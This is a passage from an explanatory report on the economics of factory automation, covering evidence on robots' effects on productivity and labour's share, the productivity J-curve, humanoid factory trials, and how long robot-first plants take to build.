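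To check their method, Koch and colleagues tested whether firms were already ahead four years before they reported using robots. In the simplest comparison, future adopters produced about 7% more than expected. After the reweighting, the estimated lead was still about 7%, but it was no longer statistically significant, only because the estimate had become less precise. Koch and colleagues take the loss of significance as a sign that their method works, but some of the gain they attribute to robots may still be due to selection.

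A better test needs a reason to automate that is unrelated to the firm's own prospects. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, used productivity gains at foreign suppliers of industrial equipment. When a supplier becomes more productive, the French firms that already bought from it have a new reason to automate, whether or not they have just won an order. This approach covers industrial equipment in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of robots.

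### What adopters gained

| Change after adopting robots | Koch and colleagues, Spain | Acemoglu and colleagues, France, each firm counted equally | Acemoglu and colleagues, France, weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (Spain) or value added (France) | Almost +25% | +20% | +9% |
| Employment | About +10% | +11% | +5% |
| Output per worker (Spain) or value added per hour (France) | About +14% | +10% | +4%, not significant |
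| Total factor productivity | +0.4 to 1% a year | +2.4% | −1.1%, not significant |
| Labour's share | −5 to −7 points | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |

The 14% figure for Spain is the rise in output per worker, calculated from the rises in output and employment. Koch and colleagues report that the output gain came within four years of adopting robots. But the survey collected data on robots only every fourth year, so a firm could have had them for up to seven years by then.

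In the French figures that weight firms equally, value added per hour rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by 2.4%. Roughly three-quarters of the gain in labour productivity therefore came from using more capital per hour. The hypothetical shaver line where robots replaced five workers was an extreme case of this. The 2.4% figure depends on prices, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that adopters' export prices fell, so the physical gain was probably somewhat larger.

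The French gain in total factor productivity disappears when larger firms get more weight in the estimate. One possible reason is that the study treats a firm that bought one robot arm the same as a firm that bought a hundred. Another is that many large firms already had robots before 2010, so buying more changed less.

In Spain the yearly gain in total factor productivity was small, but it may build up. Koch and colleagues assume in their model that a firm keeps nearly all of last year's productivity and adds a little for each year that it uses robots, so ten years of use would raise total factor productivity by about 4 to 10%. When they split the sample, only exporters gained, by about 1.3% a year, perhaps because they sell enough to keep the robots running, which fits the importance of volume in the payback examples. Adopters' productivity held up better than that of other Spanish firms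 until 2007, but did markedly worse from 2007 to 2014.

*Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity* (Dinlersoz and Wolf, 2018) uses a 1991 US Census Bureau survey of about 10,000 plants in five industries, including machinery, electronics and transport equipment. Each plant was scored from 0 to 5 on how much it depended on automation and invested in it. Plants with a 10% higher score had about 1.2 to 1.4% higher output per production worker, and their output per production worker also grew faster over the next five to ten years.

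Dinlersoz and Wolf controlled for plant size, age, union contracts and industry, but they could not rule out that better plants automated more. Output per *production* worker can also overstate the gains, because it rises when technicians and engineers replace operators, even if the plant employs as many people as before. In the journal version, Dinlersoz and Wolf (2024) conclude that the most automated plants are large and have high total factor productivity. That would be consistent with automation raising productivity or with better plants automating more.

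### Whole industries and countries

Some of what adopters gain comes from their competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when robot adoption among its competitors rises by 10 percentage points, a French firm's employment falls by 2.5% and its value added by about 2.1%, although the value-added estimate is imprecise. In Spain, non-adopters cut about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half.

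This makes the gains in output a poor measure of how robots affect a country as a whole. The gains in output per hour are less misleading, because value added and hours fell by nearly the same proportion at the French competitors. Moving work from less productive firms to more productive ones also raises the industry's average productivity.

Industry-level studies include these shifts. *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It also found higher total factor productivity and lower output prices. The 2015 working-paper version puts average labour productivity growth in those countries at 2% a year, so robots would account for nearly a fifth of it. Steam power added about as much per year in Britain, but for about four times as long.

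Industries that grow fast or pay high wages have more reason to buy robots, so selection can also bias comparisons between industries. To address this, Graetz and Michaels calculated what share of each American industry's hours in 1980, before robots were common, went to occupations that robots could later take over at least in part. This share predicts how many robots an industry bought, but it cannot depend on how the industry grew after 1993. Estimates based on it also showed that robots raised productivity. The estimates would still be misleading if the same industries were changing for other reasons, such as moving their simplest work abroad.

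The estimate is large for such a small part of the capital stock. Computers and communications equipment added 0.6 to 1 point a year in Europe and the United States between 1995 and 2005, but their services were worth at least five times as much as those of robots. Robots may have been unusually productive. The estimate may also include gains from new fixtures, software and layouts that firms installed at the same time.

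Graetz and Michaels also found that each further increase in robots brought a smaller gain in productivity. Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in *Robots at work*, extended the analysis to 25 countries and the years up to 2017. They ranked industries by how much their robot use had grown and compared the top with the bottom. From 1997 to 2007, labour productivity grew 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points a year faster in the top industries than in the bottom ones. From 2008 to 2017 the gap was only 1.3 to 2.8 points.

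In the later period, the productivity gains came mostly from working fewer hours instead of producing more. Almeida and Sequeira suspect that newer robots replace workers without doing the work much better. But the ranking shows only which industries added more robots, not how many more, so the gain per robot could have changed differently. The later period also begins with the financial crisis, and its main estimate is no longer significant under a stricter statistical test.

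Studies of China often have to estimate who uses robots. *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023), which is about workers' health, shows a common method. It divides the national number of robots in each industry by that industry's employment in 2000, then assigns the result to each prefecture (an administrative region) according to its mix of industries:

$$\text{exposure}_{c,t} = \sum_s \ell_{c,s} \times \frac{\text{robots}_{s,t}}{\text{workers}_{s}},$$

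where $\ell_{c,s}$ is the share of prefecture $c$'s workers who were in industry $s$ in 2000. Suppose that carmakers have 40 robots per 1,000 workers nationally and textile firms have one. A prefecture with half its workers in each industry gets an exposure of 20.5, whether its own car plant has a thousand robots or none. This can be a reasonable way to study regions, but it cannot show what robots did in any particular factory. Other researchers use surveys that ask Chinese firms whether they have robots, which has the same limits as the Spanish survey.

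*Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of research on technology and employment, reports that every robot study in its productivity and income group found that robots raise productivity. The review counts studies by the direction of the effect they found and does not pool their estimates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not any particular size. The size seems less stable, since Almeida and Sequeira roughly confirm Graetz and Michaels's results for the years before 2008 but not for the years after.

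### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers. It equals the hourly wage divided by value added per hour, so it falls whenever productivity rises faster than pay. At French adopters, value added per hour rose by about 10% and the hourly wage by less than 1%. If workers received 60% of value added before, they would receive

$$60\% \times \frac{1.009}{1.10} \approx 55\%$$

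afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues measured a fall of 4.3 points, which is close to this. They note that workers usually get a larger part of the gains when productivity rises for other reasons, such as a new patent.

The fall was similar in the 1991 American survey, where total pay was 29% of sales at the least automated plants and 24% at the most automated. Production workers' share of sales was 17% at the least automated plants and 9% at the most automated, while other staff's share was slightly higher at the most automated. Koch and Manuylov (2022), in *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption*, found that robots in Spanish firms raise the productivity of all inputs together and also make each hour of work more productive, so a firm can meet the same demand with less labour.

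A few large firms can pull down labour's share for a whole country. In French manufacturing, labour's share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose by 2.4 points at the average firm. The average firm was small and had no robots, while the firms that adopted them were large, grew further and paid workers a smaller share than before. Suedekum and Woessner (2019), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, found a similar pattern in six European countries from 2004 to 2013. Robots raised productivity most at the firms that were already the most productive, and sales became more concentrated in those firms.

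Graetz and Michaels, however, found no significant effect on labour's share in the 2015 version of their paper. The fall in labour's share at a few firms that adopt robots may be hard to detect across a whole industry.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a factory takes work that official statistics mostly do not count as investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this distorts measured productivity. While a firm is reorganizing, it uses labour and capital to produce unrecorded assets, such as a better layout or trained staff, so its productivity appears to fall. Later it benefits from those assets, and its productivity appears to rise more than it really has. A graph of measured productivity over this period is shaped like a J.

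In a hypothetical shaver plant with 100 workers, ten spend two years redesigning the line instead of making shavers.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making shavers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the line | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value added from shavers, per year | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| **Measured value added per worker** | **$100,000** | **$90,000** | **$120,000** |
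| Redesign work, valued at $100,000 per worker | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| **Value added per worker, counting the redesign** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** | **$120,000** |

Measured labour productivity falls by 10%, although everybody is working as productively as before. From year 3 the error goes the other way. The plant now has a new layout that cost $2 million and appears in nobody's accounts. If the firm needs a 15% return on it, the layout costs $300,000 a year to use. With other inputs costing $10 million a year, total factor productivity seems to rise by 20%, but the true rise is

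$$\frac{12}{10.3} - 1 \approx 16.5\%.$$

A study's result therefore depends on how long after adoption it measures productivity. The French study compares 2010 with 2015, so it combines firms that had used robots for four years with firms that had just bought them. If many of the newer adopters were still in the dip, the study understates the long-run gain.

The dip can also be a real loss of output rather than a measurement problem, as it was when General Motors' robots stopped the line at Hamtramck.

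### Industrial AI in American plants

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this dip in Census Bureau surveys. They studied AI used in factories, including machine vision, driverless vehicles and AI-guided robots, as well as software for scheduling, quality control and maintenance. The main survey, from 2021, predates ChatGPT and similar tools. A companion paper, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI that year. It also finds that more productive plants were no more likely to use AI, so selection may distort these results less than those of the robot studies.

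McElheran and colleagues scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, capital, management practices and other digital technology.

A second method gave a loss of about 44%. It compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, assuming that this answer affects productivity only through the use of AI. The two groups' AI use differed by only about 8%. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, the productivity gap between them was probably under 5%, and the method multiplies that gap by about twelve to get its estimate. It also multiplies the effect of any other difference between the groups. For instance, a manager who names expertise as the obstacle has presumably thought about using AI, and may run a better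 plant for that reason. McElheran and colleagues ran checks on the assumption, and they say the 44% applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having expertise. The 1.33% estimate is a safer guide to the average plant.

The length of the dip is unknown because the surveys do not give the year in which each plant adopted AI, and the performance data end in 2022. Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. At that rate, a plant could make up a 1.33% loss within four years but would need more than a century to make up a 44% loss. These growth figures exclude plants that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was.

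Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked, such as regularly reviewing production targets and tracing the causes of faults. Younger plants had fewer established habits to disrupt, but they also tend to have newer machines and more recent layouts, and the study does not separate these advantages. In Damron's study of cotton mills, new mills also adopted electricity more easily than old ones.

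The study also found signs that plants had physically reorganized. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished products between steps, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. The extra stock suggests they needed larger buffers while the new process was unreliable. McElheran and colleagues conclude that much of the early productivity loss came from real disruption, not only from uncounted investment.

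### What the data leave out

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins a survey of workers' attitudes with two American manufacturers. An aerospace firm in Ohio hired an integrator to set up a robot that loaded and unloaded parts. The robot stopped often, and the operators could do the job faster by hand. A cutting-tool maker in New Hampshire spread robots and advanced machines throughout its factories and trained its staff to run them. Both firms would simply count as adopters in the French or Spanish data.

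An average gain of 10% could therefore come from very different groups of firms. Perhaps every adopter gained about 10%. But if one adopter in five had redesigned its factory and gained 40%, and the others had gained 2.5% from drop-in automation, the average would be the same:

$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 2.5\% = 10\%.$$

In the second case redesign would be worth 16 times as much as drop-in automation, and the existing studies could not detect it.

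Some surveys come closer to measuring reorganization. The American surveys of 1988, 1991 and 1993 covered 17 technologies, including flexible manufacturing cells, driverless vehicles and automated storage. The 1991 survey has the best information on investment but does not record which of the 17 each plant had. The Spanish survey records whether a firm controls several production systems through a central computer. Koch and colleagues found that this raised output, though by less than robots did. It would help to know whether robots raise output more at firms that also link their machines this way. McElheran and colleagues come closest to measuring reorganization. They observe management routines, stocks between production steps and the general type of production process, but not the floor plan.

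Closing the gap would take a survey that follows the same plants for about ten years and records when each one installed robots, how many it has, and whether it also changed its layout or product at the time. The survey would need to count physical output, the hours of technicians and contractors, and the parts and subassemblies that suppliers make, so that moving manual work elsewhere is not mistaken for a productivity gain. It should also list spending on integration and reorganization separately. This looks feasible, because the Census Bureau added McElheran's questions on AI to an existing survey, and 68% of the plants contacted in 2021 responded.

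Researchers could compare four groups of plants: those that changed nothing, those that only added robots, those that only redesigned, and those that did both. Suppose output per hour rose by 4% with robots alone, 15% with redesign alone and 30% with both. The combined gain would be 11 points larger than the sum of the separate gains, consistent with the prediction of robot-first design's advocates that the two changes reinforce each other. If plants that did both gained only 19%, the sum of the separate gains, firms could redesign now and buy robots later, as Boothroyd's example of the two-part product suggests.

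Plants that redesign are probably also better managed, so selection would bias this comparison too. Some plants have to rebuild for reasons unrelated to their management, such as a fire or the end of a lease. A fairer test would compare those that designed the new building around robots with those that restored the old layout, though even these plants choose which layout to use.

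## Will humanoid and AI-guided robots make redesign unnecessary?

Humanoid robots may let some existing plants put off rebuilding. But as of late 2026, most of their published factory results come from trials in which they move parts between other machines. High-volume plants would still gain more from a layout designed for robots. The AI that makes humanoids more capable also works in ordinary robot arms, which makes redesign cheaper.

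### The case for robots that fit the old plant

A humanoid can use the same aisles, benches and tools as the worker it replaces. The consultancy Bain argues in *Humanoid robots at work* that it can therefore work in existing plants without extensive refitting. In the example of the converted shaver line, integration, product redesign, building work and lost output made up $1.76 million of the $2 million outlay. A robot that could take a worker's place would avoid most of these costs.

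One robot design can also serve many customers, so its maker can spread the engineering cost over thousands of machines, whereas an integrator often designs a gripper for a single station. The Chinese company AgiBot had produced 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

When a product changes, the owner could retrain a humanoid instead of scrapping a robot cell. Cang Yu, a vice-president at the robot maker Galaxy General, says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that even battery packs of the same specification can have labels in different places for different carmakers. Cang adds that refitting a line takes so long that the next model often arrives before the current one has paid for the work. Cang's company sells humanoids, but manufacturers told Sanneman and colleagues much the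 same about ordinary robot cells.

The human shape also helps with training. AI models learn physical tasks from examples, which engineers can collect by putting sensors on people at work or by having people steer robots remotely. Policy Gradients points out that such recordings transfer most easily to a robot with a similar body. The American company Figure tested the value of its data on human behaviour by sending humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without that data, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

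Even some enthusiasts expect these advantages to be temporary. RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) concedes that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than a legged robot does and that a fixed arm welds better than a humanoid. It predicts that humanoids will dominate for roughly the next decade because the world already suits the human form.

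### The case against a human shape

Policy Gradients calls humanoids "transition labor". They are worth buying once they cost less than workers, but putting them in an unchanged factory would bring only part of the possible gain, as it did with electric motors. A humanoid's arms contain the same kinds of parts as an industrial robot's, and its legs and torso mostly carry the arms to the workstation. If the work stays in one place, the factory doesn't need to pay for legs. A human-shaped robot can't do some other jobs at all, such as lifting 2,000 kg or working in extreme heat.

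General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. In *Humanoid robots won't be the future* (2026), Sviat Dulianinov also expects purpose-built robots to prevail over humanoids, but he is chief executive of Bright Machines, an automation supplier that sells purpose-built robots.

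Mikell Taylor, GM's head of robotics strategy, takes a position between the two camps in McKinsey's *The next act for robotics*. Taylor thinks the human form is a good starting hypothesis, since much of the remaining work needs two hands and good perception, but the robot could still turn out to be a torso on wheels or one bolted to the floor. Taylor also thinks car plants are probably due for a rethink like the one Kiva brought to warehouses.

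Any robot on a car assembly line also has to be very reliable, because a stoppage can cost thousands of dollars a second, according to Taylor. Like other robots, humanoids face a trade-off between speed and safety when they work near people. A legged robot may also fall over if somebody cuts its power.

### What humanoids have done in factories

The table covers the best-documented cases. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that make or test the robots.

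| Plant | Task | Robots | Speed | Success rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Spartanburg, South Carolina, 2025 | Loading sheet metal for welding | One in spring 2025 | 84 seconds per load required; result not given | Over 99% targeted; result not given | Pilot, finished |
| BMW, Spartanburg, 2026 | Sorting parts into trolleys | Not given | Slower than people | Not given | Trial |
| Xiaomi, Beijing, March to July 2026 | Loading nuts | Two in March | 76-second cycle in March | 90.2%, rising to 98% | Trial |
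| Xiaomi, Beijing, November 2026 | Sorting console covers | Two | Not given | Not given; 90% in July | Eight-hour trial |
| Longcheer, Nanchang, June 2026 | Loading and unloading on a tablet line | Eight | Not given | 100% at telling good products from faulty ones | Six-day trial |

BMW's first trial has the longest record. A Figure robot took three metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture to within 5 mm, and ordinary robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 running hours over an 11-month deployment. At three parts per load, the robot made about 30,000 loads, or one every

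$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600}{30{,}000} = 150 \text{ seconds}.$$

The job required a load every 84 seconds. The robot may have spent some of its running hours waiting for cars or testing, so this doesn't prove it was too slow. Figure also aimed for zero human interventions per shift but did not publish the actual number.

The robot took about 1.2 million steps and walked more than 200 miles, or about 40 steps and 11 metres per load. Kiva's gains came from eliminating this kind of walking. The forearm, which has to fit three directions of movement into a small, hot space, failed most often. Figure redesigned the forearm's wiring for the next model.

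Accounts of the trial's scale also differed. Fortune (2025) reported that Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had described a "fleet" of robots doing "end-to-end operations" at BMW, while a BMW spokesperson described a single robot doing one limited chore. BMW Group (2026) later called the project a successful pilot.

Figure's newer robot is now learning a harder job at Spartanburg. It takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) argues that fixed automation can't do this, because the parts may have shifted, turned or slid behind one another and the robot also has to pull the trolley. But BMW already uses driverless vehicles to take the full trolleys to the line. Figure's argument does not rule out the Kiva solution, in which a vehicle could in principle also bring the trolley and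 the container to a stationary pair of arms with cameras.

In March, two Xiaomi humanoids worked for three hours under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). They loaded self-tapping nuts, which cut their own threads, on a 76-second cycle, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that by July the success rate had risen from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers.

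If the cycle time stayed the same, a robot with a 98% success rate fails about every 63 minutes, twice as often as a person with a 99% success rate. Xiaomi cut its failure rate almost fivefold in four months, and two more improvements of that size would take its success rate past 99.9%. Those improvements may be harder to achieve, because the failures that remain are often the unusual ones. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, notes that the 98% applies to one task and that people still had to step in.

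In November Xiaomi released a video of two humanoids sorting console covers for a full eight-hour shift. The company said the robots corrected problems without human intervention. But it did not publish the number of parts sorted or the success rate, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). A blog post that Maxam cites says the robots recharged twice, about every three hours. A plant running them around the clock might need spare robots to cover the charging, while a fixed arm stays plugged in.

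AgiBot makes the strongest reliability claim. According to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, its G2 robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, with a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds. That rate would allow up to 26 failures over the 140 hours of running that AgiBot reports, or about one every five hours. The release also gives an output of up to 310 units an hour, but one robot on that cycle performs only about 185 operations an hour, so either it handles more than one unit at a time or the 310 includes more than one robot.

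Other projects are at earlier stages or have published less:

- BMW tested a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon in Leipzig, Germany, in December 2025, and BMW Group scheduled a pilot for summer 2026.
- Hyundai is training its Atlas robot in Georgia to move and sort parts, and may eventually deploy about 25,000, according to the Chinese trade site RFID World.
- Tesla stopped making two car models in part of its California factory to make room for producing its humanoid, Optimus. This shows how much Tesla expects to sell, but not how well the robot works in a car plant.
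- The electronics manufacturer Foxconn has formed a joint venture with Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, according to Fortune (2025). It concerns AI-guided robots in general, so it is not evidence about humanoids.

A few robots have moved beyond trials. Galaxy General says its machines have replaced people in material handling and picking on production lines at the battery maker CATL since they passed acceptance tests in March. In 2025 the car-parts maker Fulin bought nearly 100 AgiBot robots for a factory in Mianyang, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). The AgiBot robots have two arms but move on wheels.

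Most of these jobs involve carrying parts from one automated system to another. At BMW, the Figure robot moved parts from the racks to the welding arms. At a warehouse in Georgia, two humanoids from Agility Robotics carry bins to a conveyor, and OODA Loop's *Humanoid Robots Finally Get Real Jobs* calls them a "flexible bridge" between less versatile machines. A humanoid in these jobs replaces some systems integration as well as a worker. Assembly, where most of the people in a car plant work, is harder, and Taylor expects it to stay heavily manual for a long time.

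### How fast a humanoid has to be

The shaver line gives a rough idea of when a humanoid would beat a conversion. Agility's cost estimate for its next humanoid works out to about $80,000 a year. Suppose humanoids replace seven of the ten people on each of two shifts, which saves $1.12 million a year in wages, and the firm needs a technician on each shift, as on the converted line. If the robots work at half a person's speed, the firm needs 14 of them instead of seven. The table compares total savings after all costs for a product that lasts five years and one that lasts two.

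| Route | Five years | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven humanoids, as fast as people | $1.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Ten humanoids, at 70% of human speed | $0.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Fourteen humanoids, at half speed | −$1.0 million | −$0.4 million |
| Converted line | $2.3 million | −$0.3 million |
| New line designed for robots, if the firm needs another line anyway | $4.0 million | $0.5 million |

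If the product lasts five years, converting the line saves more than using humanoids, even ones that work as fast as people. If it lasts two years, humanoids working at 70% of human speed save more, because the firm can give them other work but loses much of the money it spent on the converted line. The new line saves the most over five years, partly because it replaces nine people per shift.

The comparison favours humanoids in some ways, because it assumes that retraining them is free, that they never need a spare while charging, and that the line has room for the extra robots. None of the trials has shown a humanoid assembling something like a shaver, and BMW's robots are still slower than people at moving parts. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) judged several people a better investment than one humanoid in most factories. But Agility's estimate is for one expensive machine, and the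 results would change quickly if prices fell. At $40,000 a year, even the half-speed humanoids would save the firm $1.8 million over five years.

### When AI makes redesign cheaper

The same improvements in AI could also reduce the cost of redesigning factories around robots. If a camera and a trained model can find a part that is out of place, the factory needs fewer fixtures and feeders, and a slight change to the part may not require rebuilding the cell.

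AI does not remove the need for good product design. In the example of the pin and the hole, AI guidance and a cheap chamfer work better together than either does alone. A camera that measures the housing removes most of the error from the moulding and the fixture. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot and the carmaker SAIC-GM have developed a robot for the battery line of an electric Buick that positions itself to within 0.1 mm and takes about two seconds per unit. That is twice the 0.05 mm that the pin allows without a chamfer, but well within the 0.55 mm allowed with one. The AgiBot robots on the tablet line are accurate to 1 mm, so they might miss the hole even with the chamfer.

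Policy Gradients lists jobs that fixtures never made regular enough for conventional robots but that AI-guided arms could take over. Workers still grind excess metal off castings by hand because each casting is slightly different, and take apart car batteries by hand because designs vary between makers and generations. Shipyards have started to use AI-guided welding robots in a few narrow roles, and some manufacturers have automated parts of wire-harness assembly. So far, though, AI in existing industrial arms mostly handles repetitive and predictable movements.

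AI can also shorten set-up and reprogramming. Integrating AgiBot's G2 into a production line took less than 36 hours, according to the press release. Fang and colleagues put the changeover for a new phone model at four to eight weeks, but that covers a whole factory, while the 36 hours may cover only one or two stations. The 36 hours also exclude time spent training the robot beforehand. Figure took about four months to get from its first tests at BMW to full deployment, and Xiaomi took four months to get its nut-loading robot from 90.2% to 98%. A drop-in robot therefore needs integration too, but its maker can copy the trained software to the next plant, whereas each plant needs its own steel fixtures.

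The converted shaver line shows what such savings would be worth.

| Change | Outlay | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 million | 2.3 years |
| Line stops for 36 working hours instead of 320 | $1.72 million | 2.0 years |
| Integration costs half as much | $1.52 million | 1.8 years |
| Both | $1.24 million | 1.4 years |

With both savings, the line would break even on a product that lasted only 17 months. But the halved integration cost is an assumption, and the 36 hours is AgiBot's claim about its own robot.

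Simulation helps at an earlier stage, before anyone buys equipment. Engineers build a software model of the line, check that each arm can reach its parts without hitting anything, and run thousands of virtual shifts with random breakdowns to see where half-finished products pile up. They can then try another layout. For the 50-station line with buffers, a simulation could find where output would lie between 77% and 94% of full speed. BMW Group (2026) reports that its Spartanburg plant already uses 3D simulations to improve processes before components reach the line, but the company does not say how much time or money they save. The plant also simulates workers' movements, since people still do the assembly there.

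A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the plant, and the integrators who found a pole in their robot's path had a design that no longer matched the site. Robots that have to cope with variety also succeed too rarely in simulation to meet factory standards. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world data. It set a record on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, by succeeding 57.6% of the time, up from the previous best of 46.6%. AI-guided robots, too, are more reliable in a structured environment. Xiaomi's robots do much better at the nut station, where they practised one job for months with the same parts.

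### Matching the machine to the work

For a stable product made in large numbers, purpose-built cells and a robot-first layout have the advantage. Each station repeats one movement millions of times, so legs add cost and a general-purpose hand adds points of failure. Humanoids could still do the work left between cells while engineers work out how to automate or eliminate it. The case for redesign would weaken if a humanoid matched a fixed arm's cycle time and failure rate on the same task for several months, at a similar total cost, but nobody has published such a test.

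AI could change high-variety work the most, because low volumes never justified fixtures for each product. An arm with cameras at a fixed station suits jobs where parts can be brought to the robot, such as grinding castings, while a mobile robot with two arms suits jobs spread around a building. The mobile robot needs legs mainly if it has to handle stairs or uneven floors, which few factories have on their production lines. The most useful evidence would be how long a robot takes to learn a new part and its success rate in the first hour afterwards. Xiaomi's rise to 98% shows that a robot can master one part, but not how quickly it can learn others.

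The case for drop-in robots is strongest at old plants that cannot close for conversion. A plant that is the only source of a part may lose more from a 16-week stoppage than from years of inefficient work, and its owner may not want to rebuild a line that has only a few years left. The robots' usefulness depends on how many hours each one runs before someone has to help it. If each robot needs help every hour, the plant has replaced assembly workers with robot minders. Reports of Xiaomi's eight-hour shift and AgiBot's 140 hours are early evidence, but Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi's July report left out uptime, the level of autonomy and the number of parts. Repeat orders from plants that paid the full price would be stronger evidence than more videos.

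Firms can also combine the routes. Taylor expects carmakers to adopt the new robots quickly, and expects process designers who have worked with them to then ask whether a different product or line would let the robots do much more. Electrification followed roughly this order, as factories adopted group drive before unit drive and kept it for a long time. Humanoids that make an old layout tolerable could similarly delay a better one, especially if a firm has just spent several million dollars on a fleet.

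## How fast could robot ability turn into industrial output?

A firm can redesign, build and start up one robot-first plant in roughly two to four years. Converting a whole industry takes far longer, because firms replace only about a twentieth of their equipment each year. Some researchers forecast that a fully automated economy could double its output every year or so, but they assume that robots can already do almost any physical job.

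### From a working robot to a running plant

A robot has to do a job reliably before anyone plans a factory around it. Robot arms have reliably moved rigid parts of known shape for decades, so firms can build robot-first plants now. Nobody knows when robots will have enough dexterity for most assembly work. Xiaomi's humanoids needed four months to reach 98% on a single job.

Engineers then redesign the product and the process. One plastic mould takes at least 13 weeks in Whitney's model, and changes to a car's wiring have to wait for the next version of the car. TSMC took 21 months to automate the unpacking of raw wafers.

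Construction takes longer. American factory projects that cost $100 million or more and finished in 2024 or 2025 took 27.7 months on average, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. Those that cost $10 million to $100 million took 18.4 months. These averages exclude the time firms spend choosing a site and getting permits before construction starts.

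A new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, while most Western ones take two years or more, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began.

Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months by one estimate. A firm can sometimes redesign the product and process without putting up a new building, as with Ford's Louisville plant for its three-section pickup.

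The last step for a single plant is ramp-up, when the firm finds and fixes the faults that keep the plant below planned output. Practice shortens ramp-up a great deal, as at Ocado, where it fell from 32 weeks to three.

| Step | Robot-first plant | Drop-in robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can do the job | Available now for rigid, regular parts | Unknown wait for most assembly work |
| Redesign of product and process | A few months to two years | Little or none |
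| Construction | 18 to 28 months in the US, 6 to 12 in China, 6 to 10 for a conversion | Little or none |
| Ramp-up | Three weeks to more than six months | About four months for one job in the Figure and Xiaomi trials |
| Spread to other plants | Depends on how often firms replace plants | Depends on how fast makers can produce robots |

Including a year of redesign and six months of ramp-up, a large American plant would take almost four years and a Chinese one about two and a half. Overlapping the steps would save some time.

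### How often firms replace their factories

The equipment in American durable-goods factories was 9.2 years old on average in 2022, close to a record, according to Silverado's *Assessing U.S. Competitiveness in Durable Goods Manufacturing*. If firms buy the same amount every year and every machine lasts equally long, the average age is half the lifetime. Machines would then last about 18 years, and firms would replace

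$$\frac{1}{18.4} \approx 5.4\%$$

of them a year. Buildings last much longer. JLL's *Overcome the challenges of aging manufacturing facilities*, a property firm's guide, reports that half of American advanced manufacturing plants are between 30 and 60 years old.

Firms can build factories faster when they have a reason to. American spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the amount of construction rose by less.

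Past innovations spread at very different speeds. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, nearly all of which required new heavy equipment. On average, it took 7.8 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. Adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it cost more relative to a firm's assets.

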